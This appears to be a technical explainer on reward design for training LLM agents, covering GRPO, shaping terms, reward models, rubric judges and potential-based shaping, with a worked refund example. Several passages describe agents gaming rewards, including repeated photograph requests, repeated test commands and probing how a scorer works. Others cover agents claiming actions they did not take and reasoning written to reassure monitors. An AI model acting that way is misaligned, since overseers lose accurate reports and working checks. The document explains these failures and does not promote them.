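# Dense rewards, learned reward models and LLM judges as supervision for an agent's intermediate steps

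## How an agent's rollout is scored

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's first large-scale use on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's preferences between replies. Developers then applied it to mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers, and since about 2024 they have also used it to train agents. An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment through tools, such as a search engine, a command line or a shop's order system, and reads each result before choosing its next action.

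An agent may take dozens of actions before it receives a score. Some of its decisions determine whether the attempt succeeds, while others don't affect the result but still matter to whoever set the task. Developers have three main ways to add information to a pass-or-fail score: hand-designed reward terms, reward models trained on data, and language models prompted to act as judges. What an agent can learn from these signals about its intermediate decisions depends on what they measure and where in the attempt they apply.

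### Steps, rollouts and policies

A step is one turn of the agent, usually some reasoning and one action or message. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and observations. The state is the situation in which the agent takes a step. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build the state from the latest observation, such as the source code of a web page, and the history of earlier actions. The policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes its weights.

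The same terms apply to single tokens and to whole turns. Yang and colleagues set out the usual account of a model that writes a single answer, in which the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The action fully determines the next state, which is the current text plus that token. For agents, Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats the model's whole response at a turn as the action. The next state then depends on what a tool returns or how a customer replies, and the agent can observe only part of the environment.

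The outcome reward is a single score for the final answer or end state of a rollout. A typical example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks about two amounts of money. The agent succeeds only if it processes that return, changes nothing else in the database, and includes both amounts in its messages. It can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes.

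Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a rollout's success or failure. It gets harder as rollouts get longer, because a single score at the end has to cover more steps. Zhang puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software-repair set-up where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### Four refunds

For example, a customer might tell a shop's service agent that a kettle arrived damaged and ask for a refund. Shop policy requires the agent to verify the claim before paying, for instance by requesting a photograph. The customer has placed several orders, so the agent must also pick the right one, and a photograph of the damage doesn't help identify the order number. The outcome reward is 1 if the right order is refunded and 0 otherwise.

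Suppose the agent attempts this task four times, and that the four rollouts cover every combination of the two decisions.

| Rollout | Claim | Order refunded | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | verified | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | not verified | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | verified | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | not verified | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The last column comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that many developers now use by default. An advantage states how much better an action or rollout did than some baseline. Older methods get the baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward from each state. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of G rollouts of the same task, scores each, and uses the group itself for comparison:

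$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout i then receives the same advantage. Training makes all those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Doing without a critic saves a lot of memory, since a critic is typically a language model as large as the one being trained and, as Yang and colleagues note, doubles the memory that training needs.

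For the four refunds, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each receive (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and C and D each receive −1. The agent chose the right order in A and B and the wrong order in C and D, so training strongly favours choosing the right order. It verified the claim in A (+1) and C (−1) and skipped verification in B (+1) and D (−1). Both choices average zero, so training on these four rollouts favours neither.

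The size of the advantages depends on whether and how the formula uses a standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of rollouts when computing it, which gives the standard deviation of 0.5 above. Other implementations divide by one less, which would make the advantages of the four refunds ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out that this choice matters in small groups. Zhang's formula omits the standard deviation, which would give advantages of ±0.5. The advantage for verification is zero in all three versions.

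Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, for example, its advantage is about +2.6. If all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

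Tan and colleagues also object to the baseline. The group mean estimates how well the agent does from the start of the task, but GRPO keeps using it after the situation has changed. In rollout C, the agent may still write the customer an accurate and polite closing message after refunding the wrong order, but the tokens of that message receive −1 like everything else in C.

### Shaping terms, reward models and judges

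Reward shaping adds designed terms to the task's own reward so that learning goes faster. In its basic form the reward at step t becomes

$$r'_t = r_t + F_t$$

where r is the task reward (zero until the end, in most agent training) and F is the added term. The shop might pay 0.2 whenever the agent calls the tool that requests a photograph. Yang and colleagues list the common targets of such terms: the length of the response, its format, its style, its readability, and progress from step to step. Designers cannot in general add a term without changing which policy scores best, although one family of terms, built from a number assigned to each state, provably avoids this.

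Some shaping terms apply to single steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives each tool call a reward of −1 if it fits a pattern such as repeating the same command or issuing commands that do nothing, and 0 otherwise. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) applies penalties one stage later, to the advantage. A verifier decides whether the agent solved the task, and a separate annotator penalizes the specific message that contains a malformed tool call, a repeated call or a similar error, so that message loses credit even if the rollout succeeds.

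A reward model is a model that learns to produce the score. The usual training data are comparisons: people, or another language model, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns scores into predicted choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward model. Training adjusts r to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that 73% of people choose the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt doesn't change them, so a score of 3 by itself doesn't show that a response is good.

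An outcome reward model scores a finished response or rollout, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given what came before it. PRMs mostly learn from labels on individual steps instead of from pairs of whole responses. Developers get those labels from annotators or from the results of sampled continuations.

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. A developer prompts a language model to grade a response, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe the standard procedure. The judge reads the task, the response and one criterion, and outputs true or false. A program repeats this for all K criteria and computes

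$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k,0)}$$

where z is 1 for true and 0 for false, and w is the weight. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault; it lowers the sum above the line and does not count below it, so a response that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores 1.

Suppose the rubric for the refund task gives 5 points for refunding the right order, 3 for verifying the claim and 2 for telling the customer the amount, and the agent states the amount every time. Rollout A then scores 1.0, B 0.7, C 0.5 and D 0.2. The rubric separates A from B, which the outcome reward could not do, but only if the judge assesses the transcript correctly. Judges' accuracy varies a lot with the task.

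Any of the three signals can apply to the end product, the whole rollout or a single step. All nine combinations are possible in the refund task.

| Signal | Final answer or end state | Whole rollout | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping term | a deduction if the last message runs too long | a deduction for the total number of tool calls | −1 on a repeated command |
| Reward model | a score for the last message | a score for the transcript | a PRM's score for the request for a photograph |
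| LLM judge | rubric items on the last message | rubric items on the transcript | a verdict on one action, given the record up to that point |

Each added signal also creates a new opportunity for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Yang and colleagues cite the classic case of a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, the service agent earns 0.2 for requesting a photograph, so it could request one and issue a refund without looking at it. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes a similar problem in programming. Its reward includes a check, made partly by a judge, that the agent kept trying to fix a failing program, and an agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times.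 The −1 penalties are meant to block such tricks, and their designers allow no positive values at that level so that the agent cannot exploit those too.

In rollout B, by contrast, the agent skipped the required verification step and scored 1, but it would also have scored 1 if it had verified, so skipping the step did not raise its score. B shows a gap in the reward, which doesn't penalize the skipped step, but an agent can skip the step without exploiting that gap.

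### Dense in time, dense in criteria

Researchers call a reward dense when it carries more information than a single pass or fail. It can be dense in time, arriving at many steps of the rollout, or dense in criteria, adding up many checks but still arriving once, at the end. The literature uses the term loosely. Zhang describes the reward model of ordinary chatbot training, which gives one number for the entire response, as providing a "dense" signal, while Zhang and colleagues call a judge's single score for an entire response sparse.

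Suppose an agent plans a holiday, and a program checks the finished plan on twenty points, such as the budget, the dates and the distance from the hotel to the station. If the plan passes seventeen, that score is much more informative than "fail", and it lets GRPO rank two imperfect plans. But the program checks only the finished plan, which doesn't record how the agent made it. If the agent searched for flights at step three, before it had read the customer's dates, the score doesn't show whether that search caused all three failures or whether the agent noticed later and searched again.

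Checks can instead be applied to the record of the rollout. *AgentLTL* (2026) applies weighted rules to the sequence of tool calls, for example that the agent called a certain tool, that it called that tool before another, and that it made at least three calls of a certain kind. The weighted results are combined into one compliance score for the rollout, which forms part of the reward in GRPO. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly gives each rollout a rubric score for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, and a yes-or-no label for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The paper calls the rubric score a process reward, although it combines many criteria into one number for the whole rollout.

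A score of this sort can indirectly teach the agent about a step. GRPO converts the rubric scores of the four refunds (1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) into advantages of about +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The rollouts that verify average +0.51, and those that skip the check average −0.51. But every token in B receives +0.34, including those with which the agent decided to skip the check. B therefore makes the mistake more likely, and training corrects this only because other rollouts in the group outweigh it. The correction requires enough rollouts, and they need to differ at the steps that matter.

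A reward that is dense in time can act on the step itself. *DeepSeekMath* also defines a version of GRPO for step scores. It pools all step scores in the group, normalises them by their mean and standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose each refund has only two steps, the decision about verification and the decision about the order, and a step scorer gives 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The eight scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so each 1 becomes +1 and each 0 becomes −1.

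| Rollout | Advantage at the verification step | Advantage at the order step |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 + 1 = +2 | +1 |
| B | −1 + 1 = 0 | +1 |
| C | +1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |

Verifying now receives an average credit of +1 and skipping receives −1, while the signal about the order is as clear as before. B's skipped check is no longer rewarded. Credit is still slightly misassigned because the first step also receives the second step's score, so C's correct verification gets 0.

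All of this assumed that the scorer could already identify verifying as the right step. More frequent rewards don't by themselves give it that ability. Zhang and colleagues divide a judge's single score among the tokens of the response, in proportion to how strongly each token influenced the score, so that the shares add up to the original. The agent receives a reward at every token, but these rewards only teach it which tokens influenced the judge, because the judge did not assess whether each step was right.

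### Why a step stays underspecified

A step is underspecified if the training signal does not determine which of the available actions is right. The refunds example shows one way this can happen, and small changes to that example show two more. The three cases need different remedies.

Suppose first that the photograph often shows the packing slip with the order number. Verifying then helps the agent find the right order, say by raising the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The outcome depends on the step, but a handful of rollouts will not reveal the effect. With n rollouts that verify and n that don't, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 0.7/√n. For a ten-point difference to be two standard errors from zero, n must be 196, which means almost 400 rollouts to evaluate one decision. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. Split evenly, these give a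 standard error of 12 points, which is larger than the effect.

Real training is less wasteful than this because a model carries over what it learns from thousands of similar tasks, but long rollouts make it more wasteful. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. This is a rule of thumb based on variance, which grows with the number of turns. In standard errors, the factor would be about ten. Zhang cites experiments in which agents trained on one score per rollout fell into repetitive behaviour because the training signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

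In the extreme case, the agent never tries a step at all. GRPO can only compare the rollouts it has sampled, so if all four skip verification, adding checks on the final database will not make the agent try it. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that look for security flaws in program code. Most real verdicts in that task depend on evidence from other parts of the program, which the agent must fetch with tools. When GRPO rewarded only the correct verdict, the agents degenerated into predicting without evidence. To fix this, the developers first trained the model on a stronger model's investigations, so that GRPO would have investigations to compare, and then made the reward depend on the cited evidence as well as the verdict.

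Collecting more rollouts won't help the agent learn to verify claims, because the outcome here doesn't depend on verification. A single group can misleadingly suggest that it does. If the agent happens to produce A, B, B and D, the one rollout with verification receives +0.58 and the three without it average −0.19, so training pushes towards verifying. A group of A, A, B and C pushes equally hard the other way. Over many groups these pushes cancel, and the estimated value of verifying approaches its true value under this reward, which is zero. A better credit-assignment algorithm would only estimate that zero more precisely. The signal to verify has to come from outside the outcome reward, through a shaping term, a step scorer or a rubric item written to reward verification.

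Yao and colleagues write that a reward of 1 on their benchmark, τ-bench, may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might issue a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) counts such cases. It ran three 2025 models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, then used GPT-5 as a judge to check the transcripts for six faults: actions against policy, false statements about policy, claims to have done things the agent had not done, misreported data, disregard for the customer's wishes, and unanswered questions. The judge found at least one fault in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and domain. In retail, counting only successful runs without these faults lowers GPT-5's success rate from 0.79 to 0.58 and Mistral-Large-3's from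 0.68 to 0.16.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 successes that the language-model judge had flagged for violations in the airline domain and confirmed about 94–95% of them. Their check could not find violations that the judge had missed, and for one of the three agents the judge was the same model as the agent. The percentages may well differ for newer models, but any model can succeed despite violations, because the reward checks only the final database and a few required phrases. Training on credit from the outcome alone can also reinforce bad intermediate behaviour whenever the rollout eventually succeeds, which is the reason *Intern-S2-Preview* gives for penalising single messages.

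If the shop has no written policy, people may disagree about whether the agent should ask for a photograph of a cheap kettle. A fraud investigator would say yes, but a manager who worries about losing customers might prefer to refund at once and accept a few false claims. When people disagree about a step, there is no settled answer for a signal to convey. Yang and colleagues note that annotators disagree substantially on open-ended work such as creative writing, and agents' tasks involve many small decisions of this sort. One example, from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, is whether an agent may book a table through one website when the user named another.

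A learned scorer will still produce a number for such a step. If annotators split evenly between rollouts A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent to verification. If 70% prefer A, the fitted lead is 0.85 points, and training then pushes every agent towards A in every shop, including those whose managers prefer B. More annotators would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not resolve the disagreement. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide how the agent should act, for example in a policy document like the one each τ-bench agent receives. Cao and colleagues rely on that document for two of their six checks, and they acknowledge that their method can't capture norms that experts follow but never write down.

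## What published training systems score

Nearly all published methods for training language models judge a step by the final reward of its rollout, as Yang and colleagues note, although older reinforcement learning research offers alternatives. Developers' reports describe what earns the final reward and include a few cases in which a single step receives its own reward or penalty.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

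In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on two models that reason at length before they answer, the Chinese developer DeepSeek explained why it decided against scoring steps. The models mostly solved mathematics and programming problems in a single response, so they were not agents in the sense used here, but the reasons are relevant to agents too.

The first model, R1-Zero, was trained only with rule-based rewards. A program compared its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran its code against test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and trained with GRPO.

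This reward did not score the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek left that out partly because it hypothesised that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The model apparently learned to check its work although no rule rewarded checking. Mathematics suits an outcome reward because checking can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which verification in the refund task cannot do.

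DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek writes that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

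DeepSeek had similar trouble with tree search, in which a value model rates partial answers and the system continues the promising ones. Search could improve answers when the value model was trained beforehand. But it remained a significant challenge to improve the value model and the model that writes the answers together through repeated rounds of search and training.

DeepSeek gives no measurements in its discussion of PRMs, and it says its failures don't show that the methods can't work. It grants that a PRM is good at ranking several responses and at guiding a search, but says these advantages were small compared with the extra computation in large-scale training.

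The three reasons don't apply equally to agents. An agent's rollout divides naturally into turns, although one turn can still contain several decisions. Judging whether a step was right is no easier, because a search query that returns nothing useful may have been the best one the agent could write with the information it had. DeepSeek raises the reward hacking objection against learned outcome reward models as well as PRMs.

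DeepSeek nevertheless used learned reward models for the second model, R1, where it had no rule to apply. For helpfulness, it trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. For safety, it trained another on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run plotted in DeepSeek's report, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on competitive programming fell.

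### Rubrics, judges and rewards for single actions

By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had dropped reward models that output only a number. It now trains a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO. It uses rules and test cases for tasks whose results are easy to check. For other tasks, a language model evaluates the specialist's rollouts using rubrics. The judge is the same model that performs the tasks, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations and produces "highly robust scoring", but gives no accuracy figures with that claim.

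A judge that shares its weights with the agent may have the same gaps in its knowledge. If the model hasn't learned that a refund requires a photograph, it could fail to ask for one as the agent and then overlook the omission as the judge. A rubric item that names the photograph would reduce this risk. DeepSeek doesn't specify in its description of the judge whether it scores a rollout as a whole or in parts.

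*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses rubrics, to train a model for "deep research", in which the model searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. At each step the model can think, call a tool, cite a source or give its answer. A judge then scores the response as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each rubric item, but does not score the individual steps. The half mark lets training distinguish a partly supported claim from an unsupported one.

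*AgentCPM-Report* (2026), which also concerns long research reports, does reward single actions. It has separate rewards for planning, retrieval, writing and deciding when to stop, used mainly to train one step at a time. Training on complete rollouts uses a further reward for the quality of the whole report. The stopping decision earns 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reference determines which choice is right, so this step is no longer underspecified, but the reward's usefulness depends on the reference. If an agent could reasonably stop after either the fourth or the fifth revision and the reference answer is the fifth, stopping after the fourth still earns 0.

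Other developers add terms that steer behaviour across a whole rollout. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 uses an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among sub-agents working in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = r_{\mathrm{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\mathrm{finish}}$$

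The first term is the outcome of the task. The second rewards a real gain in speed over working in sequence, and the third rewards the orchestrator when all its sub-agents finish. The second and third terms encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work early in training. Moonshot gradually reduces their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so the final policy optimizes only the task outcome and gets no reward for starting needless sub-agents.

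The table compares these designs with *Intern-S2-Preview*, which penalizes individual messages. Where a cell is empty, the developer may still use something of that kind.

| System | Checked by rule or verifier | Reward model or rubric judge | Where the score applies | Step-level and auxiliary terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | final answers, test cases, format | reward models for helpfulness and safety | the finished response | format and language consistency, once per response |
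| *DR Tulu* | | rubric items worth 0, 0.5 or 1 | the response | |
| *AgentCPM-Report* | match with a reference on when to stop | rubric questions on qualities such as relevance, depth and novelty | single actions and the whole report | separate rewards for planning, retrieval, writing and stopping |
| Kimi K2.5 orchestrator | | | the whole run | gain in speed and completion by sub-agents, both reduced to zero |
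| *DeepSeek-V4* | easily checked tasks | the model itself, guided by rubrics | the rollout | length penalties that differ by reasoning mode |
| *Intern-S2-Preview* | whether the agent solved the task | | the outcome and single messages | penalties for malformed or repeated tool calls |

### When a small penalty decides the result

A reward term with a small weight can still have a large effect on training. If all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, their rewards differ only by the auxiliary term, and GRPO enlarges that difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

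Length penalties can cause this problem. *DeepSeek-V4* uses different length penalties to train three modes, from quick answers to maximum effort. Suppose the shop's service agent loses 0.01 of reward whenever it takes an extra turn to request a photograph. In the original group of four refunds, the outcome still determines most of each advantage, and the penalty changes it by only about 0.01.

With more training, the agent may learn to choose the right order every time. If two rollouts in a group then verify the claim and two don't, their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 1 and 1, which the formula converts into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The penalty now pushes the agent to skip verification as hard as the outcome reward earlier pushed it to choose the right order. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would still favour skipping, but they would be ±0.005.

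This is one reason to reduce an auxiliary weight to zero, as Moonshot does, instead of leaving it small. How much the final reduction matters for Kimi K2.5 depends on how its training normalizes rewards, and the public material has too little detail about the optimizer to reproduce the method.

A model can also learn to prefer short responses without a reward term that favors them. DeepSeek's computing cluster may interrupt a job at any time. If the system restarted interrupted responses from the beginning, short responses would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to produce shorter ones. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the point of interruption.

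### A signal at every token

*DeepSeek-V4* combines more than ten specialist models into one by training a student model to match their probabilities instead of to maximize a reward. The student generates its own rollouts, and at each token, training compares its next-token probabilities with those of a specialist acting as teacher. This "on-policy distillation" replaces the stage in which the previous version was trained on a mixture of rewards.

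A common simplified form of the method gives each token the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \log\frac{\pi_E(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where π_E is the teacher, π_θ is the student, x is the prompt and y_{<t} is the text before token t. The advantage is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the one the student chose, because it finds the simplified form unstable.

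Distillation gives the student a signal at every token, but that signal only reflects what the teacher would probably do, so it doesn't correct flaws in the reward that trained the teacher. Suppose a specialist teacher learned the refund task from the outcome reward alone and verifies half of the claims, while the student verifies 80%. Treating each choice as a single token, the simplified formula gives verification an advantage of log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and skipping an advantage of log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. Training then makes the student skip more often, until it also verifies only half of the claims. If the teacher had learned from a rubric that required verification, the same method would pass on the habit of verifying.

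### What graders read

A grader can score only what developers show it, which may be the final message, the record of actions and tool results, or the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers).

In training R1, DeepSeek applied its helpfulness model only to the final summary, which kept the assessment on what was useful to the reader and limited interference with the reasoning. It applied its safety model to the entire response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content anywhere in it.

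DeepSeek also rewarded R1's chain of thought directly, for the proportion of its words in the target language, because R1-Zero had often mixed languages. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually declined without this term and remained stable with it. With the term, mathematics results stayed about the same and programming results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the output was easier for people to read. The term gives one score for the whole chain of thought, based only on its language, so it can't identify a mistaken inference or penalize a wrong argument.

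OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked good, a model could learn to write reassuring text that no longer revealed why it acted, and people who monitor that text would lose a source of warning. The drawback is that individual reasoning steps aren't scored.

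In the refund task, a grader that cannot see the agent's reasoning could still tell whether the agent requested a photograph, but not whether it did so because the policy requires it or only because the request might be checked. Training still affects the hidden reasoning, because GRPO reinforces the reasoning tokens of a successful rollout even when the reasoning is unsound.

A grader could use an agent's actions and tool results without reading any of its reasoning. DeepSeek's system for running agents logs every command and its result in order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using this log to resume interrupted jobs, trace changes and replay sessions, but doesn't mention grading. A step scorer would need much the same record, plus a standard for judging which commands were right.

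Agents may also target the scoring system itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to act mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. The finding doesn't show which training signal led to this behavior.

### What the research literature counts

Academic papers discuss step scoring more than these developers' reports do. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers methods for building PRMs and two main uses for them. A PRM can rank or guide attempts while a model works on a problem, or it can supply rewards during training. Early work mostly used PRMs for ranking, which DeepSeek also found promising. Math-Shepherd used step scores as training rewards in mathematics, and Web-Shepherd and GUI-Shepherd extended PRMs to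 agents that operate websites and graphical interfaces.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, published from January 2024 to July 2026, and places 167 of them under training. Of these, 130 are labeled "rl", for reinforcement learning, and 37 are labeled "supervision", which in the paper's discussion covers process reward models and related ways to obtain a denser signal. Chen and colleagues interpret the ratio as a sign that researchers have worked more on dividing up a fixed reward than on designing a finer one. They also warn that the two categories overlap, since GRPO may itself partly function as a process reward.

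The count is limited evidence because a single annotator classified the papers, largely with automatic clusters and keyword rules. Each paper received one label for its main contribution, so a paper that used a PRM's scores in reinforcement learning was counted on only one side of the split. The annotator checked 85 papers by hand and estimated that about one in twenty was wrongly included in or excluded from the survey, but this check did not measure errors in the split between 130 and 37.

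The choice of searches may have favoured the larger group. One of the eight initial searches was for agentic reinforcement learning and credit assignment, while none named process reward models. Each search returned at most 250 results, so the totals partly reflect which searches were run. A later search for missing topics, including the theory of credit assignment, contributed 14 of the 167 training papers. The figures therefore don't show that researchers favour one approach by three and a half to one.

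These paper counts are even weaker evidence about commercial training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection under-represents unpublished industrial work and systems described only in technical reports or blog posts. Counting papers also gives a small experiment the same weight as the training of a widely used model.

Developers' reports are better evidence of how models are trained in practice, but they rarely isolate the effect of a reward. DeepSeek changed its model architecture, training data and method of combining specialists between V3.2 and V4, so V4's results can't show whether replacing numerical reward models with a rubric judge helped. DeepSeek's test of the language-consistency term is more informative because it compares training with and without that term, though only on one small model. Published designs also can't show how common step scoring is, because developers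 who keep their rewards secret may use it too.

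## What is proved about shaping terms

Shaping terms of one form can stay in the reward until training ends, unlike the auxiliary terms that Moonshot reduces to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding such a term never changes which policies are best.

### The telescoping sum

The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

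$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. When γ = 1, delay makes no difference, and the shaping term is the change in potential, which is positive when the agent moves to a better-rated state and negative when it moves to a worse one.

Over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaping terms add up to

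$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. All rollouts from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, whatever the agent did along the way.

A policy's quality is its average total reward, so shaping also shifts every policy's quality by the same amount. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *HarnessMDP* (2026) states that the shaped objective equals the task objective minus the average potential of the starting states. No policy can influence that average, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

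The same cancellation works from any later state. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. With shaping, this becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The correction is the same for every action available in s, so it can't change which action is better. The identity holds for any policy, so this kind of shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

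Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from positive linear rescaling of the reward, any other transformation may make a worse policy score best unless the designer can assume more about the task. Other terms aren't always harmful, but the designer has to check each one against the task and the ways an agent could collect the reward.

### Circles on a bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

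Their shaping term broke the requirement that the reward be a difference in potential. If the potential had been, say, the negative of the distance to the goal, then with γ = 1 the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding back, and a full circle would have added nothing to its total.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a short line of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. One move forward and one move back then give a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more reward than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for every move away from the goal, the two moves total −2, the same as without shaping.

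A shaping term can have the right form at every step and still violate the condition on the end of the rollout. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), crediting Grześ (2017), states that in tasks of finite length the potential of every terminal state must be zero. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum, and the total shaping reward depends on the state in which the rollout ends.

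This condition matters in work on language models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a learned score for the quality of a model's reasoning to its reward and presents a proof that the best policy stays the same. In its derivation, however, the shaping terms for a complete response add up to the score of that finished response, so two correct responses to the same question would receive different totals if their reasoning scores differed. The score may be useful to optimize, but it adds a preference for responses with higher reasoning scores, which a potential of zero at the end would have removed.

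### A potential for the kettle

Suppose the shop wants its service agent to verify damage claims. It assigns a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the agent has already requested a photograph, and 0 to all other states and to the end of the conversation. With γ = 1, the agent in rollout A gains 0.2 when it requests the photograph and loses 0.2 when the conversation ends, so its total remains 1.0. The agent in rollout B skips the request, so it gains and loses nothing and still ties with A at 1.0.

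A plain bonus of 0.2 for each request has no matching deduction at the end. It separates the two rollouts, giving A 1.2 and B 1.0. But an agent that requests ten photographs and then refunds the wrong order gets 2.0, more than either rollout, and seven requests would be enough to beat both.

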